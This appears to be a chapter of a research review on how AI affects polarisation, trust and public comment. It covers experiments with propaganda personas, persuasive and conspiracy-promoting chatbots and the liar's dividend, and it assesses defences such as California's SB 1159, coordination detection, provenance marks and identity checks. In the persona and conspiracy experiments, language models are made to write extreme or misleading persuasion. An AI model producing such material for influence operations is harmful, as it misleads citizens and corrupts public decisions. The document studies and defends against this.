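In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) examines when a powerful group would divide the public on purpose, whereas most people who worry about polarisation treat it as a side effect of something else, such as social media. The analysis uses a mathematical model, not data on real campaigns.

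The model has a ruling elite, such as a government, and a public whose members each support or oppose one policy. In each period, circumstances determine whether the elite wants the policy or its opposite, and the elite can't know in advance what it will want next. It can only do what a majority supports, although an even split lets it choose. It can pay to change people's minds, and each extra percentage point costs more than the last. Opinion then stays where it is until somebody pays to move it again.

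Kunievsky measures polarisation by how close the public is to an even split. A country split 50–50 therefore counts as maximally polarised, even if nobody cares much about the issue or dislikes the other side.

Suppose 90% of the public supports a policy that the elite also wants, but there is a 50% chance that the elite will want to reverse it next year. Getting its way is worth 100 to the elite each year, and moving opinion by x points costs x²/20, so 10 points cost 5 and 40 points cost 80. If the elite waits, it has a 50% chance of paying 80 next year to bring support down to 50%, an average cost of 40. If it lowers support to 77% now, it pays about 9 today and has a 50% chance of paying about 36 next year, an average total of about 27. So the elite does better by eroding support for a policy it currently favours.

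If persuasion cost twice as much, the elite would leave opinion at 90%, because moving it to 50% in one go would cost 160, more than the policy is worth, and spreading the work over two years would not save enough. Cheaper persuasion can therefore lead a single elite to divide the public. When the model runs for many periods, every move the elite makes brings opinion closer to an even split, where the elite can get either policy at no cost.

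Kunievsky also offers a proof that lower persuasion costs make the elite move opinion further at each step. The proof assumes that the value the elite places on each future state of opinion stays fixed, although cheaper persuasion would change that too. The simulations don't have this gap, and they also show the elite moving opinion further when costs fall.

The calculation changes in another version of the model, where two elites that always want opposite things take turns in power. At the original price, a rival who takes over next year would pay up to 100 to overturn a majority, enough to move opinion about 45 points. If the first elite raises support from 90% to 95%, at a cost of about 1, reversing the policy would cost the rival more than it would pay. Without a rival, the first elite would have lowered support to 77%.

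But if the price halves, the rival could spend about 63 to overturn even unanimous support, so no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, low costs again push opinion towards an even split. Rivalry therefore protects agreement only while persuasion stays fairly expensive.

The result depends most on the assumption that the elite doesn't know what it will want next. A party that always wants lower taxes has no reason to weaken support for them. The result also requires that a bare majority be enough to change policy, since a 50–50 split would not let the elite choose if a change needed two-thirds of the public. The model assumes that persuasion lasts, but in the experiments that followed people up, most of the effect of AI conversations wore off within months. In the model, the party out of power also cannot campaign, and the damage that division does, such as political violence,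 does not affect the elite.

A government that followed this logic would sometimes campaign secretly against its own popular policies. Most exposed operations pushed only one side. The French advertising agency that had Claude rewrite stories in opposite political directions was an exception, but it may have done so only to attract more readers.

### Personas that answer their opponents

AI personas can become more extreme in an argument, at least in what they write. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small language models that can run on an ordinary high-end computer play eight political personas. The personas replied to 180 posts from the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In a separate run, they replied to the comment that each original poster had found most convincing.

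Depending on the model, between 42% and 64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies to the original posts counted as extreme. The range rose to between 69% and 85% when the personas had to answer the convincing comment.

An AI judge scored these replies using one of the four models that had written them, and no person read them. A persona rebutting an argument may also state its ideology more openly without becoming more radical. The personas' instructions made a large difference too. When answering opponents, an aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona was extreme at least 94% of the time with every model, while an empathetic, analytical one was extreme 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. An operator could probably make personas calmer by changing their instructions.

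The experiment can't show whether such replies would make readers more extreme, put them off or bore them.

### Conversations that reduce hostility

Experiments with human participants have mostly tested whether AI can bring people closer together. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of 3,960 American partisans, many of whom talked to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. People tend to avoid such conversations with real opponents. In one study, participants found three minutes of discussing immigration with a real opponent about as unpleasant as almost ten minutes of contemplating their own death. They found three minutes of discussing it with a chatbot about as unpleasant as five minutes of contemplating their death.

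After a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot about environmental policy, people rated the other party 4.3 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. This seems to be partly because they learned more about the other party's views. Democrats had thought that the average Republican opposed green products, when he moderately supported them. The chatbot also understated Republicans' support, but by less than the Democrats had, so it still brought them closer to the truth. In another study, 67% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose to talk to a real opponent afterwards, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. But in a final study, most of the extra warmth faded within a week.

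In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) measured hostility and opinions separately. They had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. They compared each other group with people whose chatbot claimed to share their party and agreed with them.

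When people talked to someone from the other party who agreed with them, the gap between their warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 5.3 points. When they talked to someone from their own party who disagreed, it narrowed by 3.1 points, mostly because they came to like their own party less, which some people would not consider an improvement. People's views on the issue did not change noticeably in any group. At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

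Neither team built a chatbot to make people angrier, though an operator who wanted conflict might. A persona that posed as an opponent and behaved as badly as people expected could confirm their misperceptions. Its effect might also fade quickly, unless people kept meeting such personas.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later.

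The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued in favour, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects were about the same size, but very large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. In that group, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

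The difference was greater when the researchers asked people to write a social media post about the theory. After a chatbot argued against it, the share who would post in support fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot was told to argue for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, and it fell by 21 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. Nobody published the posts, so people might behave differently on a real platform.

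### Lower trust and more reading

A field experiment in Germany tested how people's trust changes when they discover how hard AI fakes are to spot. In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, gave 17,199 readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large newspaper, one of two short quizzes. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which ones AI had made, and readers got 28% of the answers right. The other asked where similar photographs came from, and readers got 88% right.

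The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered their trust in the news outlets and platforms the researchers asked about by only about 0.05 standard deviations overall. Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by about 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 3.

Yet these readers visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days. Five months later, subscribers who had taken the AI quiz were about a third less likely to have cancelled than those who had taken the other quiz.

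Campante and colleagues attribute this to the newspaper's advantage over its alternatives. Suppose a reader thinks 95% of what her newspaper reports and 60% of what she sees on social media is accurate. After the quiz, she lowers these estimates to 93% and 45%. She trusts both less, but the newspaper's lead has grown from 35 points to 48, so she has more reason to keep paying for it.

About 94% of the quiz-takers already subscribed, and the quiz had no effect on visits by those who read the newspaper least, so the result doesn't show that people who distrust newspapers would turn to them. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, which stands to gain from the finding, though visits and cancellations are harder to bias than survey answers.

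In February 2026 the team repeated the survey with a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern or trust. Readers may already have known about AI fakes by then. Their average trust rating for the newspaper was also 2.997 out of 3, so trust could hardly have risen, though it could have fallen.

AI images may do little harm to a news outlet. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real photograph or an AI image, and found little difference in how many wanted the outlet's newsletter.

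### Politicians who call real evidence fake

The liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to dismiss true evidence as fake, is one of the more worrying predictions about trust. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this prediction in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians said something offensive. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that it is hard to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

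When people had read about the scandal, both statements raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party became slightly more favourable.

Among people who had watched a politician's scandal on video, support rose in only one of four tests when the politician called the video a deepfake. In that test, in November 2022, the politician blamed opponents.

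Calling a story fake also did not work significantly better than simply denying it. Politicians could always deny stories, so people's awareness of fakes may add little to the liar's dividend. However, Schiff and colleagues point out that this awareness may also make plain denials work better than they used to.

The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was lower after the false claims than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that the journalists were right.

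Politicians may now find it easier to escape blame for real footage by calling it fake. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany real footage of an American state politician with slurred speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. People who then read the politician's statement that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership about 4.2 out of 7, compared with about 3.0 among those who read an apology. They were also more likely to think the video was fake.

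The sample was small and mostly students, and no participant saw a politician stay silent. An apology admits the offence, so some of the gap probably comes from the harm it did. Again, the false claim had no detectable effect on trust in the media.

A single survey experiment may miss what happens in a crisis. Schiff and colleagues recount that in Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on Sudan, attributes the public's reaction there mainly to motivated reasoning, in which people call footage fake because it is bad for their side. If that is right, better detection software may not persuade them.

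### AI's share of an older decline

Much of this distrust and hostility predates chatbots. In a 2019 survey cited by Schiff and colleagues, 89% of Americans said they saw made-up news at least sometimes. In Schiff and colleagues' own experiments, only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no claim of fakery said they trusted the media.

Americans' warmth towards the other party has also fallen for about three decades. Lira Luttges and colleagues equate their 4.3-point improvement with reversing eight years of that decline, or about half a point a year. On that trend, warmth would have fallen by about 2 points in the four years since ChatGPT came out, even if nobody had used it. Only a larger fall could suggest that AI had an effect, and researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as inflation and bitter election campaigns.

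The known incidents from the 2026 US midterms do little to separate these causes. The fake local newspapers that ChatGPT cited and the video that falsely accused James Talarico show that fabricated material circulated, but they don't show that voters became more hostile or trusted the result less. A fall in trust after the vote would also be hard to interpret, because the losing party's supporters usually trust elections less than the winning party's, with or without AI.

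### When distrust is sensible

People who learn that fakes are common ought to be more careful, so lower trust isn't always a loss. Whether it is a loss depends on whether they can still tell true from false.

Suppose a reader believes 80% of the true stories she sees and 40% of the false ones. After warnings about AI, she believes 70% of the true stories and 20% of the false ones. The gap has grown from 40 points to 50, so she is better at telling them apart. But whether she makes fewer mistakes depends on how common false stories are.

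| Of every 100 stories she sees | Right before the warnings | Right after the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 true, 50 false | 70 | 75 |
| 95 true, 5 false | 79 | 70.5 |

The same caution that helps a reader on a website full of fabrications hurts her when she reads a good newspaper. Misinformation makes up only a small part of most people's news, so warnings that make someone equally suspicious of everything will probably leave them worse informed.

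The German newspaper's readers seem to have adjusted fairly sensibly. They trusted everything slightly less, but read more of a source that checks its facts. However, the experiment didn't test whether they got better at telling real news from fake.

The liar's dividend is easier to judge because all the scandals in the experiments were real, so people who came to doubt them because of a politician's false claim were worse informed. In one experiment, participants were asked directly whether the politician had made the offensive remark, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. The earlier experiments showed no clear change in belief.

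People also sometimes place more trust in sources that mislead them. In the first of the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, people's trust in AI rose more after a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory than after it had argued against one. They also thought the misleading chatbot had better arguments. Someone who measured only average trust would have seen this as an improvement.

PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* reports on research in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who knew the videos were fake, though the harm was mostly temporary.

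Cameras and phones could make distrust more selective by adding a digital signature that shows where a recording came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that once most genuine recordings carry a signature, a politician can no longer dismiss those as fake, but can more easily dismiss any recording without one. An aide might then reject a genuine video from a whistleblower who had removed the signature to stay anonymous.

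### Tests of trust, hostility and opinion

A planned trial could answer part of the question about trust. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* will randomly divide about 150,000 subscribers of a large German news outlet into three groups. One group will get an article on how to recognise deepfake videos, with a quiz.

A month later, the researchers could also ask each subscriber to judge whether one news clip is real. If 70% of an untreated group judged correctly, they would need about 8,000 answers per group, only about one in six of the subscribers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 72%. They should report the results for real and fake clips separately, since a reader who calls everything fake would judge any fake clip correctly.

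To test for the liar's dividend, researchers should use recent videos to compare the effect of falsely claiming a deepfake with that of a plain denial. For written scandals, Schiff and colleagues found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between the two, with about 1,000 people in each group. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take about 4,400 people per group. If the difference proved real, and was larger among people who had recently heard about AI fakes, it would be hard to explain by ordinary denial alone.

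Measuring effects on polarisation would require a longer experiment. Volunteers could use a test social network for several months, knowing that some accounts might be AI. Researchers would randomly assign them AI opponents who argue calmly, AI opponents who argue aggressively, or none. Before the experiment, at the end and six months later, they would measure the volunteers' positions on several issues, their warmth towards the other party and their trust in the news. If aggressive opponents made people more hostile without changing their positions, then most of the persuasion experiments, which measure shifts in opinion, would miss the main harm.

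## Whether institutions respond in time

It makes sense to judge an institution's speed against the timing of the decision that a fabrication could affect. An air board that learns about forged letters a week before it votes can discount them, but eight months after the vote it can only decide whether to reopen the matter.

| Case | First known use | Public exposure | Rule or defence |
|---|---|---|---|
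| Cloned voice of President Biden in New Hampshire robocalls | 21 January 2024 | 22 January 2024 | Federal ruling, February 2024 |
| Emails to the Southern California air board | By June 2025 | February 2026 | State ban, probably from January 2027 |
| Articles by seven invented reporters, run from Iran | July 2025 | October 2026 | OpenAI's account bans, by October 2026 |
| Fake local news sites that ChatGPT cited | September 2026 | October 2026 | OpenAI's response in October 2026, only partly effective |

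The robocalls went out two days before New Hampshire's primary. The state's attorney general told voters the next day to ignore them, and within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an old law on artificial voices in robocalls covered AI voices too. The commission could act that fast because it only had to interpret an existing law.

Nobody exposed the air board emails until eight months after the vote. California's ban is expected to start almost 19 months after the vote, and more than seven years after Weiss submitted machine-written comments to Idaho's docket. The invented reporters had been publishing for about 15 months, although no one has linked their articles to a particular decision. Investigators found the fake newspapers almost three weeks before the midterm elections, but ChatGPT kept citing one of them after OpenAI responded.

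These are all cases that somebody exposed, so they probably make institutions look faster than they are.

### Washington cuts back

In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, announced it would cut back its Foreign Malign Influence Center and move the core work to other offices. ODNI said two other intelligence bodies already monitored foreign attempts to influence Americans. It also said the previous administration had used the centre and its predecessors to justify suppressing speech and censoring political opponents.

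ODNI's main example is from October 2020. ODNI says the centre's predecessor coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to a New York Post story about the laptop of Joe Biden's son Hunter, shortly before Twitter removed the story. This was during Donald Trump's first term, not under the previous administration, and ODNI's fact sheet gives no evidence that intelligence officials asked for the removal. Still, it is reasonable to worry when intelligence officials discuss domestic news with the companies that carry it.

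Cost explains little of the decision. ODNI expected to save at least $7 million a year on the centre, about 1% of the savings it expected from a wider reorganisation. The Marshall Independent's *Gabbard slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over 700 million* (2025) reports that the reorganisation cut ODNI's workforce by more than 40%.

Critics of the closure think the centre did more than duplicate work done elsewhere. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* calls it the last federal body dedicated to tracking state-sponsored interference, because the administration had already shut related units at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department. Both sides could be partly right, since analysts elsewhere may still be watching foreign operations while state officials and companies have fewer people to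 warn them.

Reports from autumn 2026 give some support to that concern. Five weeks before the midterms, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered cyber and intelligence agencies to make election defence a priority, but the administration had already reduced civilian support for election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). In October, sources described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*). Trump's 2027 budget would take another $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). These reports are good evidence of reduced capacity,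 but they don't identify an operation that succeeded because of the cuts.

American law does little to address AI-driven influence operations. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed network of AI personas on X. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* points out that prosecutors have to handle such networks case by case, using laws on sanctions, money laundering and foreign agents. Several states require automated accounts to identify themselves, but in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A federal law would also be hard to write because the First Amendment strongly protects anonymous political speech.

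### Europe's transparency rules

Since 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess each year how people could use them for manipulation, and to give approved researchers access to data. Researchers could use that data to answer questions about reach that X has left open in the United States.

The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. The version adopted in 2024 set its transparency duties to start on 2 August 2026. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a front organization with a human editor might not have to label its articles.

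In 2021 France also created its own agency, VIGINUM, which looks for foreign manipulation in public posts under the supervision of an ethics and scientific committee. VIGINUM investigated 77 stories from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 and published its findings in May 2025. That was about 21 months after the first story, too late to help anyone who had read the early ones. But its account of how the campaign paid influencers and reused false witnesses could help journalists recognise the next story sooner.

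### California's answer to fabricated comments

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on 18 February 2026, one day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation of the air board emails. He had presumably been planning it already. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), the final votes were 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, and the governor signed the bill on 30 September.

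*SB 1159*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), bans people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being has contacted a government agency, which seems to cover invented constituents as well as stolen names. It also excludes AI systems from the "persons" who have a right to comment or request records under several state laws. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would.

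The ban might not have applied to the case that helped inspire it, since CiviClick denies using AI for that client. The section that creates the ban sets no penalty. Agencies may use the verification tools that large AI companies must provide, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they would be little help with an email. The committee also notes that no agency had previously treated AI as a person, so the effect of the provision on AI personhood is unclear.

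Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that an agency could label an inconvenient critic an AI and ignore her, or demand personal details as proof that she is human. Californians can currently comment at local meetings under an alias. An official might also decide that a journalist who uses software to send the same records request to every county has gone beyond ordinary participation.

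Other laws may already cover forged comments, and a prosecutor could demand payment records and the platform's logs, which the air district apparently had no way to get. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) records the first request for an investigation, in February. The lawmakers' request followed in March. According to Sierra Club, 22 state and local officials sent it to the attorney general and four district attorneys, and it also covered the Bay Area campaign. Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by then, nine months after the vote.

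### What AI companies catch and miss

Account bans have sometimes stopped a campaign before it found an audience, but they don't affect an operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer. This makes the number of bans a poor measure of progress. Suppose there are 100 operations, 70 of them use commercial chatbots, and the companies catch 40% of those, or 28. A year later the companies catch 60%, but only 40 of the 100 operations still use their services, so they catch 24. The companies' detection rate has improved, but the number of operations that nobody has caught has risen from 72 to 76.

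Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports routinely, as social media companies learned to do over the past decade. Regular reports would give leads to researchers and journalists and help other companies act. For example, after OpenAI shared what it knew about the fake International Burke Institute, Meta found and disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram.

Her argument is convincing, although a company that writes its own reports can still leave out embarrassing cases. The reports would be more useful if they always gave the dates of an operator's first suspicious request and of the ban, so outsiders could see whether the gap was shrinking.

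Schroeder and colleagues go further and propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would combine evidence from many sources and publish verified incident reports. It could catch some of what each defender misses, but it would depend on companies and governments sharing data.

### Spotting coordination and marking AI content

Platforms can catch coordinated accounts by looking for unlikely coincidences. If unrelated users each have a 1% chance of posting about an obscure bill in a given hour, the chance that five particular accounts all do so in that hour is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But real people also coordinate, for instance when a union asks its members to write before a vote. An AI swarm can vary its timing to look like such a campaign.

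Even a small error rate affects many people. On a platform with a million real accounts and 1,000 fakes, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts will flag 900 fakes and 10,000 real accounts.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for coordination, with public audits, because this doesn't require anyone to rule on what is true. They also propose "AI shields" that users could turn on to label or hide suspicious posts, but admit that an AI swarm could file false reports to get its opponents' posts hidden. They would use simulated swarms to test the detectors and have AI companies submit new models to standard tests of persuasion.

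Provenance marks record where content came from. According to the Assembly committee, California requires large AI services to put hidden marks in the images, audio and video they generate, starting in August 2026. Large platforms must show users that information from early 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices must mark genuine recordings from early 2028. An operator can avoid the marks by running his own model or sending plain text. A real photograph with a false caption would still carry a genuine mark.

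Visibly labelling messages as AI-written may not change what people believe. In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

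The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label probably reduced the effect by 1.7 points at most. Nearly 95% of participants who were told that an AI had written the message believed the label, so its failure wasn't due to people missing it. Among older participants, however, messages labeled as AI-written were about 3 points less persuasive than those labeled as human-written.

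This is good evidence against relying on labels to weaken an argument. But the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors, and the label described the AI as an expert, which may have made people trust it more. The result is also weak evidence about fake constituents. An argument for importing cheaper drugs can be sound whoever wrote it, but a letter about what a bill would do to the writer's family matters only if that family exists, and an aide who knew it didn't would probably throw the letter away.

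### Checking who sent a message

A trusted service could check once that someone is a real person and give them a digital credential. A website could then confirm that they are human and haven't already commented, without learning their name. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising defences, provided people can still post anonymously. However, millions of people online have no official identification, and manipulators can hijack verified accounts or pay people for theirs. Requiring real names would be simpler but could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

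The researchers also suggest charging a symbolic fee for each comment. At $1 each, 20,000 forged comments would cost $20,000, which a well-funded industry campaign could afford, and a single comment from a fake policy analyst would cost only $1.

An agency could instead email every commenter a confirmation link, but a forger who set up the address himself could click it too. Planning Magazine describes milder checks, such as asking for a ZIP code or asking about the person's stake in the decision. Residents can answer these easily, but so can anyone with a list of voters' addresses.

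Every extra step also discourages some real people. Suppose an agency receives 500 real comments and 1,000 fakes, and a new check stops 90% of the fakes but puts off 30% of the real commenters. The share of real comments rises from 33% to 78%, but 150 citizens drop out. If they are mostly people with little time or poor English, the agency could end up with a less accurate idea of what the public thinks, even with fewer fakes.

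A phone call is probably better for the few messages that could change a decision. The aide has to find the number herself, because the one in a fake analyst's email will reach the operator. At five minutes a call, one employee would need about 42 weeks to call all 20,000 people who supposedly wrote to the air board, but less than half an hour to call the sources of the five most important claims in a week's briefings. A call would not have exposed the researchers whom "Mia Clark" hired, though, because they were real.

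Checking the claim itself can help when the sender passes every test. AI can pick out the factual claims in a briefing, search for evidence and show an aide the sources. This suits claims with a public record, such as a vote or a budget figure, but a search can't confirm a company's private plan to close a factory. Software that searches the open web may also treat a planted news site as confirmation. Limiting the software to trusted sources would reduce that danger, but it would then find little about a small town.

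### Regulating the people behind the software

In *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, Schneier and Sanders argue that governments should concentrate on the people who use AI to lobby. They think regulation of the technology is necessary but will always be too slow. They also think detectors are too inaccurate and would exclude people who use AI to translate or express their own views. Stricter identity checks and longer procedures might have some value, in their view, but would not weaken people who are already powerful. They oppose hiding legislative data from AI systems because the public needs it too.

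Proposed reforms would limit campaign contributions, require fuller disclosure of who pays for lobbying, and increase penalties for organisations that benefit from AI impersonation of constituents. Organisations would find it harder to claim that a contractor had impersonated constituents without their knowledge. That would matter in California, where a consultant hired the platform and nobody has said who paid the consultant.

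Lobbying disclosures revealed a funder of the Bay Area Council, the business group behind the disputed emails in the Bay Area campaign. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, used them to show that Chevron gave the group about $150,000 between April and June 2026. That spring, the air district's staff recommended delaying its water-heater rule by a year, and the group claimed victory.

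The disclosures don't give the payment's purpose, and neither Chevron nor the council explained it. The San Francisco Chronicle had exposed forged emails by March, so Chevron made this payment after at least some of them were sent. The records give investigators a lead, but they don't prove that Chevron paid for the forgeries or that the emails caused the delay.

Schneier and Sanders care most about making it easier for real people to take part, through paid leave to testify, childcare at public meetings and more direct contact with representatives. An official who knows many of her constituents relies less on her inbox to guess what they think. This would be worth doing even without AI, though it would be expensive and take years.

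These measures are weakest against foreign governments, which won't file lobbying disclosures. Schroeder and colleagues therefore also want to target the financial incentives, for example by denying revenue to content that swarms spread and disrupting the firms that sell fake engagement. Platforms that refused to comply could lose access to advertising markets or app stores.

Such rules would give regulators a great deal of power over places where people discuss politics, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials could use them to punish platforms they dislike. They are even more cautious about a proposal to let clearly labelled AI agents answer false claims, because a government could use the same agents to promote itself or drown out its critics. They would allow these agents only with independent oversight and published criteria for what counts as manipulation.

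### How to tell whether institutions are catching up

Institutions have kept up best where one body had both the evidence and the authority to act, as with the robocalls. They have been much slower to respond to suspicious public comments. The air district could see that some emails were odd but couldn't force anyone to explain them, and prosecutors, who could have, had not started to nine months later. The United States has probably fallen further behind on foreign operations, because it has reduced its federal capacity to counter them while the tools have improved, but no public figures show by how much.

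Regular tests would provide such figures. An inspector could send an agency 100 fake comments over a year, spread across minor proceedings, and withdraw each one before the decision. The agency would record how many fakes its staff caught in time and how many genuine commenters they wrongly blocked or discouraged. If staff caught 30 out of 100 in time one year and 60 out of 100 the next, that would be clear progress, but a rise from 30 to 40 could easily be chance.

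The inspector would have to update the fakes each year to match what current models can do. Otherwise an agency could improve its score by getting better at recognising old techniques while missing new ones.
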